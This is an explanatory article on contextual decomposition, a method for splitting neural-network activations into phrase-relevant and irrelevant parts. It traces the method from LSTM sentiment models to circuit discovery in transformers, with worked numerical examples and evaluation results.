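# Contextual decomposition, from interpreting LSTMs to finding circuits in transformers

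## What is contextual decomposition, and what does a reader need to know first?

Contextual decomposition (CD) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It splits each activation, meaning each number the network computes on the way to that output, into a relevant part, which comes from a chosen source such as a phrase in the input, and an irrelevant part, which is everything else. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance* for the LSTM, a type of network that was then standard in language software. Other researchers have since extended it to image networks and to transformers, the design behind today's large language models.

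CD is meant to answer questions such as how much "my favorite" alone contributes to a negative prediction for "used to be my favorite", a phrase from a Yelp review. The whole phrase is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word. In a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight, its weight was in the 93rd percentile. Murdoch and colleagues applied four older explanation methods to the phrase, and these scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, which matches how most readers would describe the phrase.

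### Why one score per word cannot show negation

CD is an attribution method, meaning it gives each piece of the input a score for its influence on the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses of such methods: the scores show which inputs matter but not how the network uses them, and different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently.

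Negation exposes a further problem, which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, illustrate with the phrase "not interesting". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores "interesting" alone at +2, "not" alone at −0.5, and "not interesting" at −3. Occlusion, a common method, deletes a word and records the change in score. Deleting "interesting" moves the score from −3 to −0.5, so occlusion gives the word −2.5, even though it scores +2 on its own.

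Another approach requires the word scores to add up to the total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does this by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Interesting" adds +2 if it comes first and −2.5 if it comes after "not", so its score is −0.25. The score for "not" is −2.75. These sum to −3, but they make "interesting" look nearly neutral and don't show that "not" reverses its effect.

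A list with one score per word leaves out the effect of the pair beyond that of its individual words, which here is −3 − 2 − (−0.5) = −4.5. CD can score a phrase of any length directly, so an analyst can score the whole phrase and subtract the scores of its parts. Murdoch and colleagues used this subtraction to look for negation in their LSTM.

### The LSTM and the transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time and carries two lists of numbers from each word to the next. The cell state is its longer-term memory. The hidden state is the part of that memory the network exposes at the current step. It feeds into the computation for the next word and, after the last word, into the output.

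Three gates regulate these two states. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. Each number multiplies one entry, so a value near 0 blocks the entry and a value near 1 lets it through. The forget gate scales the old cell state, the input gate scales the new content from the current word, and the output gate scales what passes from the cell state into the hidden state. Murdoch and colleagues built their method on the fact that this multiplication can combine information from two places in the text. When the network reaches "favorite", the new content comes from that word, but the gate that scales it depends partly on "used to be".

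After the last word, a matrix of weights W turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score for each class, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. CD decomposes the logits, before softmax. If the hidden state is β + γ, where β is the relevant part and γ is the irrelevant part, then the logits are Wβ + Wγ, and Wβ is the phrase's score. Murdoch and colleagues interpret this score like a logistic regression coefficient.

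A transformer has no cell state. It keeps a vector for every position in the text, the residual stream, and each component of the network takes its input from that stream and adds its output back into it. Barez and colleagues write the stream as a running sum. For a model with two layers,

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂,

where h₀ encodes the input words, Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads and MLP the output of its multilayer perceptron. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the sum somewhat.) This additive form is a large part of why researchers find transformers tractable to take apart.

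An attention head copies information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each position from the residual stream. It then compares each position's query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. An MLP works on each position separately. It applies a linear layer, then a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then another linear layer. Attention also involves products, since the attention weights come from queries multiplied by keys, and the head's output comes from those weights multiplied by values.

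### Circuits, ablation and patching

Unlike the original, the transformer version of CD is meant to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. In a much-studied example, indirect object identification, the model receives a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John". Researchers usually measure success by the difference between the logits of the two names, and the circuit consists of the heads that produce that difference.

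To find such components, researchers interfere with the model and see which changes impair its behavior. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, either zero (zero ablation) or the component's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mean ablation also influenced CD-T, the transformer version of CD. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, start by treating the difference between a head's activation and its mean as the relevant part.

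Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, rather than with a blank value. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation swapped for the saved one, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and state where a landmark is. Components that deal with the language or the type of sentence do the same thing in both runs, so the test can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

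Patching also has difficulty with combinations. Suppose a component works only when it receives correct signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a run on a corrupted prompt has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a normal run breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two experiments as mirror images.

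The other practical limit is compute, since each patch needs a new run of the model. The two automated methods used as baselines for CD-T deal with this limit differently.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts at the model's output and works back towards the input, patching connections one by one and deleting each connection whose patch changes the output by less than a threshold set by the analyst. In GPT-2 small, on prompts where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

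*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every patch at once. For each connection, EAP multiplies the change in activation between the normal and the corrupted prompt by the gradient, the rate at which the task score responds to that activation. This takes two forward runs and one backward run for the whole model, and the analyst then keeps the highest-scoring connections. The estimates can be poor, and on one small model they correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Overall, EAP still matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did.

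### The split, and where it stops being obvious

Contextual decomposition (CD) runs the network's ordinary forward computation while splitting each activation into two parts, β and γ, that always add up to the true activation. Each type of layer needs a rule for turning the two parts of its input into two parts of its output.

For a linear layer without an intercept (an added constant), the rule is to apply the weights to each part separately, because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. Suppose the input is (3, 4), where the 3 comes from the phrase of interest and the 4 from the rest of the sentence, and the weights are 2 and −1. The output is 6 − 4 = 2, with a relevant part of 6 and an irrelevant part of −4, and there is no obvious reason to divide it differently.

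Adding an intercept of 1 makes the output 3. Neither part of the input produced that 1. Murdoch and colleagues keep it as a third term until a later step. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) divides it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two parts, here 6 to 4, which makes the relevant part 6.6 and the irrelevant part −3.6. Both procedures are defensible, but they give different scores.

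Products raise the stakes. Suppose a gate has the value 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from the phrase and 0.3 from other words, and it scales a content value of 10, of which 6 comes from the phrase and 4 from other words. The result is 8, and it expands into four terms:

| | Content from the phrase (6) | Content from other words (4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate from the phrase (0.5)** | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Gate from other words (0.3)** | 1.8 | 1.2 |

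The 3.0 clearly belongs to the phrase, and the 1.2 to the other words. The remaining two are interaction terms, which need both the phrase and its surroundings. Murdoch and colleagues assign them to the irrelevant part, so the phrase gets 3.0 of the 8. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argue that this discards information that comes from the phrase. In their main setting, they also count the phrase's content when other words open the gate, which raises the phrase's share to 4.8.

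Nonlinear functions require a similar decision. If β = 3 and γ = −2 enter a ReLU, the output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Singh and colleagues apply the ReLU to the relevant part β alone, which gives 3, and assign the remaining −2 to γ. Murdoch and colleagues average each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts, as the Shapley value does. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) applied that averaging to ReLU in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. In this example, it gives 2 for β and −1 for γ.

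Both pairs add up to 1. Godin and colleagues say that in their version of CD the total is exact but the division between the parts is an approximation. Calling it an approximation may assume too much, since it is unclear what the true division would be. The exact total is also weak evidence for any particular split. If a rule computes the irrelevant part by subtraction, as Singh and colleagues do for ReLU, the parts will add up to the total whatever value the rule gives the relevant part. The case for a version of CD has to rest on what its scores reveal about a network and whether experiments support them.

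Murdoch and colleagues published contextual decomposition for LSTMs in 2018. The same year, Godin and colleagues adapted it to convolutional networks, which slide small filters along their input. In 2019, Singh and colleagues introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which extended the method to deeper image networks and merged features into a hierarchy. Also in 2019, Jumelet and colleagues introduced generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), which lets the analyst choose the interactions that count as relevant. In a 2020 conference paper, Jin and colleagues showed that a phrase's score still depended on the words around it, and tested their remedies on LSTMs and the transformer BERT. Hsu and colleagues released CD-T in 2024 and published it in 2025. In CD-T, the chosen source is an attention head inside the model instead of a phrase in the input.

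## How does contextual decomposition split the state of an LSTM?

At every word, an LSTM passes its inputs through nonlinear functions and multiplies the results, so the split between relevant and irrelevant parts must be carried through many such steps to the output. Murdoch and colleagues do this with two rules. One divides the output of a nonlinear function among the terms in its input. The other expands each product of a gate and its content and assigns each term to one of the two parts. The analyst picks a phrase, applies both rules word by word from the start of the text, and reads the phrase's score at the end.

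### The equations and what CD splits

At word t the LSTM computes six quantities from the word's vector xₜ, the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and the previous cell state cₜ₋₁.

| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | Scales the old cell state |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | Scales the new content |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | Scales what the cell exposes |
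| New content | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | Proposes an update to the cell |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | Carries the memory |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | Feeds the next word and the output |

The network learns the weight matrices W and V and the intercepts b in training. The sigmoid σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Both states start at zero.

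CD writes each state as a sum of two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

β holds what comes solely from the chosen phrase, and γ holds the rest, including interactions. All four parts start at zero. At each word, the algorithm computes four new parts from the previous four and the current word's vector. That vector counts as relevant if the word is inside the phrase and irrelevant otherwise, so β stays at zero until the phrase begins.

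Each choice of phrase needs its own run through the text. Scoring every word of a text with T words therefore takes T runs.

### Dividing a curved function among its inputs

When the current word is inside the phrase, the input gate is the sigmoid of the sum of four terms: W_i xₜ from the current word, V_i βₜ₋₁ from the relevant part of the previous hidden state, V_i γₜ₋₁ from the irrelevant part, and the intercept b_i. Expanding the product iₜ ⊙ gₜ requires writing the gate itself as a sum, with one contribution from each term. Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearisation and write L(y) for the contribution of a term y.

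A simple way to compute each term's contribution is to add the terms one at a time and record how much the function's output changes at each step. Suppose the phrase adds 1 to the input of a tanh and other words add 0.5. The output is tanh(1.5) = 0.905, and how much of it is credited to the phrase depends on which term is added first.

| Order | Credit to the phrase (1) | Credit to other words (0.5) |
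|---|---|---|
| Phrase first | 0.762 | 0.144 |
| Other words first | 0.443 | 0.462 |
| Average | 0.602 | 0.303 |

Each row adds up to 0.905, apart from rounding. Because tanh flattens as its input grows, whichever term goes in first gets a bigger share than it would get later. An earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, called cell decomposition, used a fixed order where the terms had a natural one. The four terms inside an LSTM gate have no such order, so CD averages over the possible ones. For two terms the rule is

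L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

This is the Shapley value with the terms of one function as the players. Murdoch and colleagues describe it as an approximation to Shapley values, while Jumelet and colleagues say that the average over all orderings corresponds to Shapley values. Both descriptions are fair, because averaging over every ordering gives the exact Shapley value for a single tanh, but CD applies the average function by function and then multiplies the pieces together, and the result is not the phrase's Shapley value for the final logit.

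Anyone implementing the rule from a later source should check its last term. *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019), a dissertation that reprints the derivation, has tanh(y₁) there instead of tanh(y₂). *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) has the same error, with σ in place of tanh. With this error, the tanh(y₁) terms cancel and each input gets half of the output, 0.453 in the example, whatever the inputs' sizes.

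The word "linearisation" can also mislead, and Jumelet and colleagues avoid it because L is still a nonlinear function. The notation L(y₁) omits the other terms, even though they affect the result. The phrase's input of 1 is assigned 0.602 next to an outside input of 0.5, but only 0.396 next to an outside input of 2, because the tanh is then nearly flat. This is one reason Jin and colleagues object that a phrase's score depends on its surroundings.

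### Putting the intercept first

The sigmoid needs extra care because σ(0) is 0.5, not 0. Adding terms one at a time accounts for the change from 0.5 to the gate's final value, but it doesn't assign the starting 0.5 to any term. Murdoch and colleagues average only over orderings in which the intercept comes first, and the only reason they give is that this improved results. Their code then assigns all of σ(b), including the starting 0.5, to the intercept.

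The restriction changes the computed contributions. For example, a gate with inputs of 1 from the phrase, 0.5 from other words and 1 from the intercept has the value σ(2.5) = 0.924. Under both rules, the table assigns the gate's value before any input is added, σ(0) = 0.5, to the intercept.

| Rule | Intercept | Phrase | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept first | 0.731 | 0.128 | 0.065 |
| All orderings | 0.670 | 0.170 | 0.084 |

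With all orderings, the phrase's own share of the gate is a third larger than when the intercept always comes first. Jumelet and colleagues object to fixing the intercept first because this makes its contribution relatively large and independent of the size of the other terms. They went back to the full set of orderings, which changed their figures but not their conclusions.

The choice of rule often affects a phrase's final score less than one would expect from the table. When the phrase supplies the content, CD counts both the phrase's share of the gate and the intercept's share as relevant. Their sum is 0.859 under one rule and 0.840 under the other.

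### Expanding the products

Once the gates are sums, the update of the cell state becomes ordinary multiplication of brackets. For a word inside the phrase, the product of the forget gate and the old cell state divides into

relevant: [L(W_f xₜ) + L(V_f βₜ₋₁) + L(b_f)] ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁

irrelevant: L(V_f γₜ₋₁) ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + fₜ ⊙ γᶜₜ₋₁

Old memory that came from the phrase stays in the relevant part to the extent that the phrase or the gate's intercept keeps the gate open, and moves to the irrelevant part to the extent that words outside the phrase do. Memory that came from outside the phrase stays in the irrelevant part, whatever opens the gate.

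The product of the input gate and the new content has sixteen terms, four contributions to the gate times four contributions to the content. This is how Murdoch and colleagues assign them for a word inside the phrase:

| Gate contribution from | × content from current word | × content from β | × content from γ | × content from intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | relevant |
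| β | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | relevant |
| γ | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Intercept | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

Any term that contains γ is irrelevant. A term that multiplies the phrase by an intercept is relevant, but the product of two intercepts is irrelevant because it doesn't involve the phrase. When the current word is outside the phrase, its row and column are also irrelevant, which leaves three relevant terms out of sixteen.

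For example, a gate might have the value 0.9, with 0.6 from the phrase and 0.3 from other words. The content might have the value 0.3, with 0.5 from the phrase and −0.2 from other words. Their product, 0.27, expands into four terms.

| | Content from the phrase (0.5) | Content from other words (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate, phrase share (0.6)** | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| **Gate, other words' share (0.3)** | 0.15 | −0.06 |

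The original rule puts 0.30 in the relevant part and the other three terms, which add up to −0.03, in the irrelevant part. The phrase therefore gets more than the whole product, 0.27. This is possible because the interaction terms have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The −0.03 is the sum of a positive term of 0.15 and negative terms totaling −0.18, so an irrelevant part near zero does not mean that the surrounding words did little. Other rules for the interaction terms, such as the one Jumelet and colleagues prefer, give the phrase a different share of the 0.27.

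The program differs from the published formulas in two details, one of which is how it treats the term that multiplies two intercepts. The paper's formula always counts this term as irrelevant, but the program counts it as relevant when the current word is inside the phrase. A word can therefore receive credit simply because the network updates its memory at that position. This description is based on a copy of the program with Murdoch's 2018 copyright notice in INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), the code repository for the work of Jin and colleagues.

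The copy also adds the current word's input to that of β before linearising the gate, so the gate has three contributions instead of four. Jumelet and colleagues merge these inputs in the same way and count fifteen products in the whole cell update, five of which the original rule keeps as relevant. Merging changes the result slightly. In the tanh example, if the phrase's input of 1 is split into two halves, the function has three equal inputs of 0.5. Each is assigned a third of 0.905, so the phrase gets 0.603, compared with 0.602 when its input is merged.

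### What happens to a phrase after it ends

The recursion continues to the last word of the text, and the rule for the forget gate determines how much is still credited to the phrase at the end. Suppose a phrase has stored 1.0 in a cell, and at each later word the forget gate is 0.95, with 0.70 coming from the intercept and 0.25 from the later words. After five words the cell still holds 0.77 of that value, but the relevant part is only 0.17, because at each step the 0.25 share of the relevant part moves to the irrelevant part. A phrase early in a long review can therefore lose credit for information that the network has mostly preserved.

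The opposite can happen when a later word closes the gate. Suppose the next word is "but" and the gate falls to 0.1, with 0.7 from the intercept and −0.6 from "but". The cell now holds 0.1. CD leaves 0.7 in the relevant part and puts −0.6 in the irrelevant part, so the phrase still has a strongly positive score after the network has erased most of its effect. This score is useful for seeing what the phrase contributed before the reversal, but it is the wrong measure of how much the phrase still drives the prediction, which depends on how the two parts cancel.

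### From the cell state to a score

The algorithm adds the relevant results of the two products to get βᶜₜ, and the irrelevant results to get γᶜₜ. It then linearises the tanh that leads to the hidden state and multiplies both parts by the output gate:

βₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ) and γₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ)

CD does not split the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues note that they could have split it like the forget gate, but that doing so did not improve results. The program computes the gate's full value and leaves the lines that would split it commented out. This choice is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the method, because CD counts the interaction as irrelevant when other words open the forget gate for the phrase's content, but as relevant when they open the output gate for the same content.

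Suppose the cell in the numerical example was empty beforehand, so that its two parts are 0.30 and −0.03. The tanh turns them into 0.292 and −0.029. Multiplying by an output gate of 0.8 gives 0.234 and −0.023, and multiplying by a final weight of 2 for the positive class gives 0.468 and −0.046. The logit is the sum of the two parts, 0.422, and the phrase's score is the first part, 0.468.

In general, the score is Wβ_T, where T is the position of the last word and W is the weight matrix of the final layer. If the final layer has an intercept, the program leaves it out of both parts. A two-class sentiment model produces one score for each class, and Murdoch and colleagues subtract one from the other for display. They found that the difference was essentially the same as either score, up to a factor of two.

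The paper's comparison of the score to a logistic regression coefficient holds in a limited sense. In a two-class model, the odds of a positive prediction are the exponential of the difference between the logits. If that difference has a relevant part of 0.468, the phrase multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and the irrelevant part multiplies them by some other factor. Deleting the phrase would remove the factor of 1.6, but it would also change the other factor, because the irrelevant part contains interaction terms that exist only when the phrase is present.

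### The sum is exact and the division is a convention

For any ordering of a function's inputs, the contributions add up to the function's total change, because each step starts where the previous one stopped. Averaging over orderings preserves this sum, and expanding a product of sums is also exact. So β and γ add up to the true hidden state at every word, and Wβ and Wγ add up to the true logits, apart from rounding error. Saphra and Lopez checked this on an LSTM language model and found a mean relative error below 0.00001 at the logits.

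The decomposition is exact however the terms are divided. For a word inside the phrase, the two products in the cell update have 24 terms, and CD puts 11 of them in the relevant part. Moving any term to the other part would leave the total unchanged, so all 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) ways to assign the terms give an exact decomposition. The orderings and the treatment of intercepts can also vary.

Saphra and Lopez treat the division of credit between the phrase and its interactions as a separate source of error, which their figure does not measure. In their example, changing the words outside the phrase might alter the relevant part, although the effect should stay mostly in the irrelevant part. Murdoch and colleagues start by defining the relevant part as the contributions made "solely" by the phrase. This definition rules out some ways of dividing the credit, but it does not determine what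 share of a tanh belongs solely to one input.

### Tests on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. One was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews of 2 to 52 words with human sentiment labels for individual phrases as well as whole reviews. This LSTM had 168 hidden units and reached 87.2% accuracy. The other was trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews and misclassified 4.6% of the test set. Yelp reviews average 160 words, so to save computation they ran the explanation methods only on a random subset of reviews with at most 40 words.

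They compared CD with four methods:

- Gradient times input multiplies each word's vector by the rate at which the output probability responds to it.
- Leave one out replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in the log probability, as in occlusion.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral text, here a row of full stops, to the real one.
- Cell decomposition splits the LSTM's output into one contribution per word.

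To score a phrase, the researchers added up its word scores for every baseline except leave one out, which can remove several words together. Integrated gradients needed considerable tuning, with advice from its creators, and still produced unusable numbers for about 6% of the Yelp reviews, which the researchers excluded.

**Single words.** They first compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, using the correlation over words in the validation set. They consider such coefficients a generally accepted gold standard when the regression predicts well enough.

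| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |

CD came first on SST, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. Murdoch and colleagues claim only that CD is competitive on single words, and they use this test as a check before turning to phrases.

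"Used to be my favorite" is an example of a strongly positive or negative phrase that contains a strong subphrase of the opposite sentiment. Murdoch et al. searched the Yelp data for such cases among phrases of up to five words. They counted a phrase as strong if a logistic regression on short word sequences gave it a score above 1.5 in either direction. They then plotted the scores each method gave to the dissenting subphrases. The distributions for positive and negative subphrases were nearly identical for the four older methods but clearly separated for CD. The older methods' scores for "favorite" evidently reflect a good deal of the phrase around it.

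**Long phrases that disagree with the review.** The next search used SST's human labels to find phrases that covered between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. One such review praises an actress for most of a sentence and then complains about her choices. Murdoch and colleagues measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones using the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions in the expected direction. It ranges from 0 for no separation to 1 for no overlap.

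CD scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the gradient method, 0.58 for leave one out and 0.33 for integrated gradients. Cell decomposition got 0 because it tended to give negative phrases higher scores than positive ones. Integrated gradients labelled 87% of the positive phrases as negative.

CD's lead over the gradient method is fairly modest, and the ranking of the baselines is almost the reverse of their ranking on single words. Murdoch and colleagues argue that the case for CD is stronger because its closest competitors here were the weakest methods on words. They were the weakest in the Yelp correlations, but on SST, the dataset used for this test, leave one out did slightly better on words than cell decomposition. CD does stand out for doing well on both tests, whereas each baseline did badly on at least one.

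**Negation.** The last quantitative test concerned interactions. In the SST training set, they looked for phrases of fewer than ten words with a negation near the start, using a list of eleven words such as "not", "lacks" and "never". The rest of the phrase had to carry some sentiment. "Isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" a negative one. For each phrase they computed

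interaction = score of the whole phrase − score of the negated part − score of the negation

CD gave clearly different interaction scores for positive and negative negations. Both groups lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in phrases of fewer than five words, so negation is an unusually strong combination in the network. Leave one out, the only baseline that can produce such scores, found some negations, but its two groups overlapped around zero. This result is the strongest support for the claim that CD extracts something a list of word scores cannot. Human labels helped to select the phrases and set the expected direction of each negation, but the interaction scores come from the LSTM alone. The phrases came from the reviews on which the LSTM was trained, so the test shows how it combines familiar phrases and is weaker evidence about new ones.

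Murdoch and colleagues also used the vector β_T, before W turns it into scores, to represent a phrase. They averaged it over all occurrences of a word or a two-part interaction and looked for the nearest neighbours. The neighbours of the interaction in "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "bad" included "awful" and "dull". They present these results as anecdotal.

### Interactions as evidence about syntax

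Saphra and Lopez turned the subtraction used in the negation test into a general measure of how much two words depend on each other. They take the relevant part of the hidden state for the pair, subtract the relevant parts for each word alone, and divide the length of the remaining vector by the length of the pair's vector. A value of zero means the pair's contribution is the sum of the two words' contributions. An idiom such as "piece of cake" should score high, since its meaning is not the sum of the meanings of its words.

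They trained a language model on Wikipedia text and applied the measure to English sentences with known grammatical structure. Words close together in a sentence interact more, whatever their grammatical relation, so they compared only pairs separated by the same number of words. Among these pairs, the interaction generally fell as the grammatical distance grew. The measure does not use the grammatical structure, so this trend is an independent sign that CD's interaction terms reflect something real about the network. It does not establish that CD's allocation is the best one, since other allocations might show the same trend.

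Saphra and Lopez also used CD to find a rule that was not apparent from a network's predictions. The rule resembled "either … or", with an opening symbol followed by a fixed number of random symbols and then a closing symbol. In one training corpus, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere, so the LSTM could memorise them. This LSTM failed to predict the closing symbol when tested with unfamiliar sequences in the middle. Saphra and Lopez then computed the probability of the closing symbol from the relevant logits of the opening symbol alone. By this measure, the network had learned the link between the two symbols, and earlier in training than an LSTM whose middle sequences were all unfamiliar. They concluded that the network had tied the rule to the memorised sequences. This conclusion depends heavily on how CD splits the state into relevant and irrelevant parts,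 because the probability in this test is softmax applied to Wβ, which the network itself never computes.

### What agreement with a simpler model can show

In the word test, a high correlation with logistic regression counts as success. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call this type of evaluation "not adequate", because a regression on individual words ignores their order and context, which an LSTM can use. For example, a method that ignored the LSTM and returned the regression's coefficients as its explanation would achieve a perfect correlation of 1.

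On SST, the LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly and the regression 83.2%, so the two must treat some words differently. That is a reason to expect even a faithful method's correlation to fall below 1. Nobody knows how large the correlation would be for a perfect explanation of this LSTM, so neither CD's lead over integrated gradients (0.758 to 0.724) nor cell decomposition's lead on Yelp shows which method describes the network better.

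Agreement still has some value as a check for gross failure, which CD passes. Both models learned from the same reviews and both predict well, so a word that is strongly positive for one should usually be positive for the other. If a method's word scores had no relation to the coefficients, that would need a good explanation.

Arras and colleagues extend their criticism to the phrase tests, because the scores and human labels in those tests also ignore the rest of the sentence. Human labels record how people read a phrase. If an LSTM misreads a positive phrase because of the complaint that follows it, a faithful explanation should reflect the misreading, but it would then score lower on the separation statistic. Murdoch and colleagues could reply that an LSTM with 87% accuracy presumably reads most phrases as people do, so wholesale reversals like those of integrated gradients and cell decomposition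 are hard to attribute to the network. That argument is persuasive only when the gaps are large. Murdoch later described validation as a recurring challenge, with each new interpretation method requiring a new evaluation scheme.

One solution is to use a task with a known answer. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add two numbers placed at random positions in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract the later number from the earlier one. All of them were nearly perfect. A good explanation should give each of the two numbers a score that follows its value, with the sign reversed for the number that the network subtracts, and give the rest of the sequence a score of zero.

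| Task and method | Correlation with the earlier number | Correlation with the later number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: ideal | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Addition: CD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction: ideal | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Subtraction: CD | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49.4% |
| Subtraction: gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |

CD was almost perfect on addition but failed on subtraction, where its results also varied widely from one network to the next. The squared difference between the network's output and the sum of CD's two scores averaged 0.05, but the outputs in this task are so small that always guessing zero would do about as well.

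Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the LSTM has to use its gates to treat them differently. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates saturate, sitting on the flat ends of the sigmoid, where CD's linearisation becomes inaccurate. The rule for products may also contribute. When CD scores one number alone, it assigns every term that involves the other number to the irrelevant part, so whatever the network computes from both numbers together appears in neither score. If so, the failure partly reflects what a single-word CD score means, and a CD score for the span from one number to the other would recover much of the missing output. Arras and colleagues scored only single positions. Still, anyone who read CD's word scores as a full account of a prediction would be badly misled here, even though the network has only one hidden unit.

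On real text, CD did much better. Arras and colleagues took an LSTM that sorts SST sentences into five grades of sentiment, used each method to rank the words in 1,849 test sentences, and deleted up to three words per sentence. They scaled the resulting changes in accuracy so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words that occlusion ranks highest scores 100. When they deleted the most supportive words from correctly classified sentences, CD scored 92 and gradient times input scored 66. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards from the output through the network, scored 97 in its best version. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the words that most opposed the right answer, and CD scored 36, gradient times input 31, and relevance propagation 49.

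These deletion tests measure the network's own behaviour, so they avoid the problems with regression coefficients and human labels. But they favour occlusion, which itself works by deletion, and they cover only single words. CD's main appeal is that it can score phrases and interactions, and the evidence for those scores on LSTMs still comes mostly from the sentiment plots of Murdoch and colleagues and the grammatical distances of Saphra and Lopez.

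## How was the method extended to image networks and to hierarchies of phrases?

In an LSTM, the hardest part of contextual decomposition is deciding how to handle the places where gates multiply content. A convolutional network has no gates, so the hard part is deciding how to handle the intercepts and the ReLU, and the two teams that extended the method handled both differently. Godin and colleagues stayed close to the original rules and applied them to small networks that read words letter by letter. Singh and colleagues found that rules of this kind worked badly on large image classifiers, so they changed the rules and used the new scores to arrange the parts of an input into a tree.

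### Rules for a network that reads letters

Godin and colleagues studied morphological tagging, which predicts grammatical features such as gender, number and tense from a word's spelling. Older taggers used explicit rules, such as relabeling a common noun as plural if it ends in -s. If such a tagger labels "mistress" as plural, anyone can trace the mistake to that rule, but a neural tagger has no explicit rules to check.

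Their convolutional network turns each character into a vector of 50 numbers and slides 525 small filters along the word. A filter of width three covers three neighbouring characters at a time, multiplies their vectors by its weights, adds up the results and an intercept, and applies a ReLU. Max-pooling then keeps each filter's highest value across the word, and a final layer turns these 525 values into a score for each grammatical class.

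The filter's sum is easy to split, because each character contributes its own term. With S as the set of chosen characters and n as the filter's width, the value at position t is

zₜ = βₜ + γₜ + b

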